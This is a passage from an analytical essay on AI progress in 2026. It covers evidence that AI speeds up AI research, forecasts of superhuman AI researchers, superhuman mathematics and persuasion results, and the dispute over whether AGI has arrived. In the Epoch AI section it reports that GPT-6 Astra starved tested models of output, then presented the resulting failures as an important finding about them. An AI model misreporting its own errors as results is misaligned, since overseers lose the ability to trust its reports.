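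That figure depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If researchers' work counted for 70 percent and computing power for 30, the same output would need only about three to five times the work. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, published in May, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

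METR's result is good evidence that AI contributes something important to AI research. It is weaker evidence about which row of the table applies, because that depends on how the speed-up changes from one round to the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the acceleration may be smaller on other tasks.

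### Forecasts of the next step

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down by a substantial amount. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be an ASI in the hobbyists' sense or very close to it.

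They extended the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try, and got a date between July and the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's result, gave February 2027.

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from one company, so they aren't independent. The full model had also just failed a test, because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's figures imply. The forecasters weren't sure what had gone wrong, and said they had published quickly and might have made errors. Their willingness to change their minds is a good sign, but their forecast changed a lot in three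 months and could change again.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

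Part of the disagreement comes from the question the panel was asked. The panel's milestone requires less superiority than beating the top experts, but it covers *every* occupation, so one profession where AI lags could delay it for years. The institute also polled the panel in April and May, before METR's investigation began. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress, superforecasters by more. This is a reason to expect the milestone earlier than the panel forecast, but underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show that a 20-year forecast is off by 20 years.

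Forecasters have also predicted advanced AI too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky once expected the singularity by 2021. Chalmers was more cautious, writing in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

The gap between AGI and ASI matters more to this question than the date of either. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would lengthen the gap to about a year and a half. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation from METR's result, superintelligence arrives within a year. Chalmers's estimate of "within decades" is the most cautious of these and the only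 one made without data from modern AI.

### What it would take to stop at AGI

Even Chalmers's argument doesn't show that superintelligence is inevitable. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists disinclination and active prevention among the possible obstacles. A decision to stop at AGI would be one such obstacle. The evidence from 2026 also comes from a company whose staff were trying to build better AI. It shows that AI can speed up the work of people who want more capable machines, but not that such machines will appear when nobody wants them.

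If AGI tends to lead to ASI, an "AGI only" policy would need constant enforcement. A company would have to limit its use of AGI to design new models, and perhaps also how many copies worked together and how fast they ran. It would have to keep to those limits even though breaking any of them would improve its products. Customers and rivals with access to the same AGI would need similar limits, because any of them could use it to start a cycle of AI designing better AI. ASI could follow AGI in as little as a year, so they would have to agree on the limits before AGI arrived.

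If the link between AGI and ASI is weak, ASI is much easier to prevent. Suppose each round of improvement needs three times as much work as the last. A company with an AGI could use it freely in research and still be far from ASI decades later, unless it raised much more money or found a new approach. Building ASI would then take a large, deliberate project, which governments could look for if they wanted to ban it.

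Outsiders would need good access to a company's research to tell these cases apart, or to check a promise to stop at AGI. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway. Checking a promise to stop would require much the same information.

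## Whether general or superhuman ability came first in recent AI

Machines were superhuman at single tasks long before any machine was general. The first broad systems were worse than people at most of what they could do. Their successors have become superhuman in some modes of thought but remain below a competent employee in others. AI has therefore not followed the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and ASI, in which it reaches the human level in everything before surpassing that level. A promise to stop at AGI depends on the same sequence.

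| Year | System | Coverage | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Beat the world champion |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, Go and shogi, with separate training for each | Better than anyone at all three |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | A wide range of tasks in text | Worse at most of them |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Much of the mental work people do on computers | Far above in some modes, below in others |

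Whether this contradicts the ladder depends on what "general" means. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser describes the first large language models as general though "barely articulate". If "general" only means broad, the ladder's order is right, because GPT-3 was broad years before any broad system could do what the best mathematicians could not. If it means at least human-level in every mode, several superhuman abilities came first.

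### Superhuman mathematics and persuasion

The clearest superhuman results are in mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit the human work it relies on.

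On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an efficient method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan within limits such as budgets. The number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

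Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so AI outdid everyone who had tried them. That is a higher standard than beating the median person or even a typical expert. But proving a theorem is only part of mathematics, and the results don't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at choosing which questions to ask.

The best results in each mode also don't all come from one system. AGI Society makes this point about a proof OpenAI disclosed in September concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the proof, and the weaker GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Anyone who credits "AI" with the best result in each mode is describing a collection of systems, while most definitions of AGI and ASI describe a single system.

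AI has also become superhuman at persuading people by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The researchers compared each change of opinion with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

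| Persuader | Average change of opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned to use more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people who took part as persuaders had an estimated ability above the AI's average.

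The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. This supports the argument that expert ability at high speed can amount to superhuman ability.

In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. All the conversations were in text, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a canvasser at the door.

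### Memory and learning on the job

AI can now learn unfamiliar tasks quickly but still has trouble keeping what it learns. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on turn-based games without instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent by early December 2026, but only with a special setup.

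The setup strongly affected its predecessor's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model at its highest effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When the setup also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 98.6 percent and cost a third less to run. The model could solve nearly all the games, but it kept losing track of its work when the setup discarded its earlier reasoning. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

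Preserving the reasoning helps within a session but not from one task to the next. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by a business research firm, notes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, says that Astra invented a notation to keep track of the games, used it once, and could not build on it in later tasks.

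In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence said that AI agents outperformed experts on one-off tasks but did badly on open-ended, long-term projects, mainly because of weaknesses in on-the-job learning and flexible long-term memory.

### Long tasks, judgement and physical skill

Measurements of how long AI can work without failing vary widely. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and usually reports the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Progress has surprised even people who study it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,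 Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the task length would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with very different data on real work, which OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The comparison implies that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

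Part of the difference comes from requiring a higher success rate. In September, Huxiu reported that GPT-6 Astra could work alone for 12 hours with 50 percent reliability, but for only 70 minutes with 80 percent reliability. METR's newer measurements have overtaken the first figure, but the drop between the two is still informative. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, it would reach 80 percent reliability on tasks of nearly four hours. The reported figure is much lower, so the model must also fail at some short tasks, as we would expect if its abilities are uneven.

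Real work also differs from a benchmark because a colleague's request may be vague or even impossible, and often no program can check the result. This lowers the companies' figures and isn't entirely the AI's fault, but people have to deal with vague requests too.

AI does worst when a task depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results of some tasks of this kind from METR's update. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

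Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on work its own staff do and judged them by the standards it applies to people. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes errors from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics. However, it could usually make a basic chart correctly on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

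Mistakes like these add up when nobody corrects them. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without considering the consequences, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Physical skill is harder to assess because companies mostly test their leading models on text and computer tasks. AGI Society lists proposed tests of general intelligence that need a body, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. It also notes that nobody has directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities in its list, though this doesn't prove that the model lacks them. But keeping AI running without people would mean operating robots in mines, power stations and chip factories, and Planned Obsolescence said in January that AI clearly could not do this.

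### Whether AGI has already arrived

When a system's abilities are this uneven, people can disagree about whether it is an AGI. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI no longer had a role in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term. Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

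*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI. Marcus expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work, and METR and Epoch AI found this pattern in November. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, also warned that a near-perfect score on its test was not proof of AGI.

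Forrester thinks critics such as Marcus keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester's own definition, from August 2025, requires software to pursue goals in different domains by learning new skills, working with people and other machines, and building tools. Forrester gives Astra full credit for building tools, because the model wrote its own program libraries while playing the ARC games. It considers Astra's learning just good enough and its collaboration the weakest of the three, and concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent".

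Forrester published its definition a year before applying it, so it can't have chosen the definition to fit Astra. But Forrester describes the first of its four stages as effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a low standard for something called general, and a system could meet it while lacking many human modes of thought.

Others think AGI arrived earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig had argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than today's models and would learn better than people do from far less reading. The two could agree about every test result and still disagree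 about AGI, because only Bach's definition requires efficient learning.

Ben Goertzel's complaint about Astra is more factual. He told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. The mathematical proofs of October and November make this hard to believe of AI in general, since no person had found them, but they don't show what Astra could have found by itself.

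Cotra's January dispute with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, was also mostly about facts. Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence that the model still could not do some useful things that people do, such as managing a vending machine at a profit. One failure can't disprove Ball's claim, because OpenAI's definition covers only "most" valuable work. Epoch AI's results are better evidence for Cotra's side because they cover several kinds of work and much newer models. However, one research group's tasks are a small and unusual sample of the economy.

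Cotra also proposed a less ambiguous milestone: a population of AI systems that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Two people who agree that AGI is already here could disagree strongly about that forecast, and they could eventually find out who was right.

One argument from the AI companies' critics is also weak. Huxiu argues that the debate would be over if AI had reached AGI, so the size of the disagreement shows that it hasn't. But people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing however capable AI becomes. Better AI might settle the dispute about Ball's claim, but it wouldn't settle whether AGI requires efficient learning or consciousness.

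Musser finds that the meaning of "AGI" has changed in two ways. Researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each success, whereas AI companies now want to remove it. The pioneers also expected AGI to become ASI later, but many people now use "AGI" for what Agüera y Arcas would call ASI, or for a conscious machine. If generality already includes superhuman ability, the question of which came first has no answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, has distinguished the two by calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

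### What the builders aimed at

Most of today's breadth came from scaling one method, which was training networks to predict the next word of a text. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas points out that doing this seemingly narrow task well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else. People who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but in language models, linguistic ability and reasoning aren't clearly separate.

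OpenAI was aiming at AGI when it built GPT-3, so breadth was the company's goal as well as a result of its method. But its developers didn't have to build each mode of thought separately, and they didn't first need a system that outperformed people at ordinary tasks. Large language models do predict text better than people, but predicting text was a means of training them, and GPT-3 was still worse than people at most of the tasks OpenAI gave it.

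DeepMind's game-playing systems are the best example of aiming at superhuman performance before general ability. AlphaZero reached superhuman performance but could only play board games. The approach remained useful, because developers now use similar trial-and-error training on broad language models.

That training seems to explain where AI is now strongest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, each mostly covering programming and mathematics. AI companies had deliberately targeted both fields, where computers can easily check answers. A measure that this training had not focused on showed no acceleration, but it covered only about a year of earlier models, so a change would be hard to detect.

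Persuasion seems to be an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted general models from four companies to rely on information, and the models beat elite debaters. Their broad knowledge and fast writing were enough for superhuman performance in this mode, without a special project to achieve it.

It is less clear how much superhuman skill in one mode helps with the others. In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar environment into a set of logical rules and planned in its own shorthand. Forrester's account of the libraries it wrote also suggests that its programming skill helped it learn something new. Marcus was impressed by the rules but pointed out that nobody knew how reliably the model could produce them elsewhere.

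Other results suggest that the benefits are limited. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. This is weak evidence, because the software gap is small and the two models were trained differently. Epoch AI's pilot experiment is more revealing. In it, Astra mistook its own error in setting up an experiment for a discovery, even though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

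The companies pursued human-level breadth and superhuman skill at the same time, often in the same model, so this history doesn't show what would have happened if they had aimed only at breadth. But a builder who wanted to stop at AGI today would have little reason to make AI better at proving theorems, because the remaining work is mostly in memory, judgement and physical skill. Trial-and-error training is hardest to apply to judgement, because people may need months to find out whether a decision was good.
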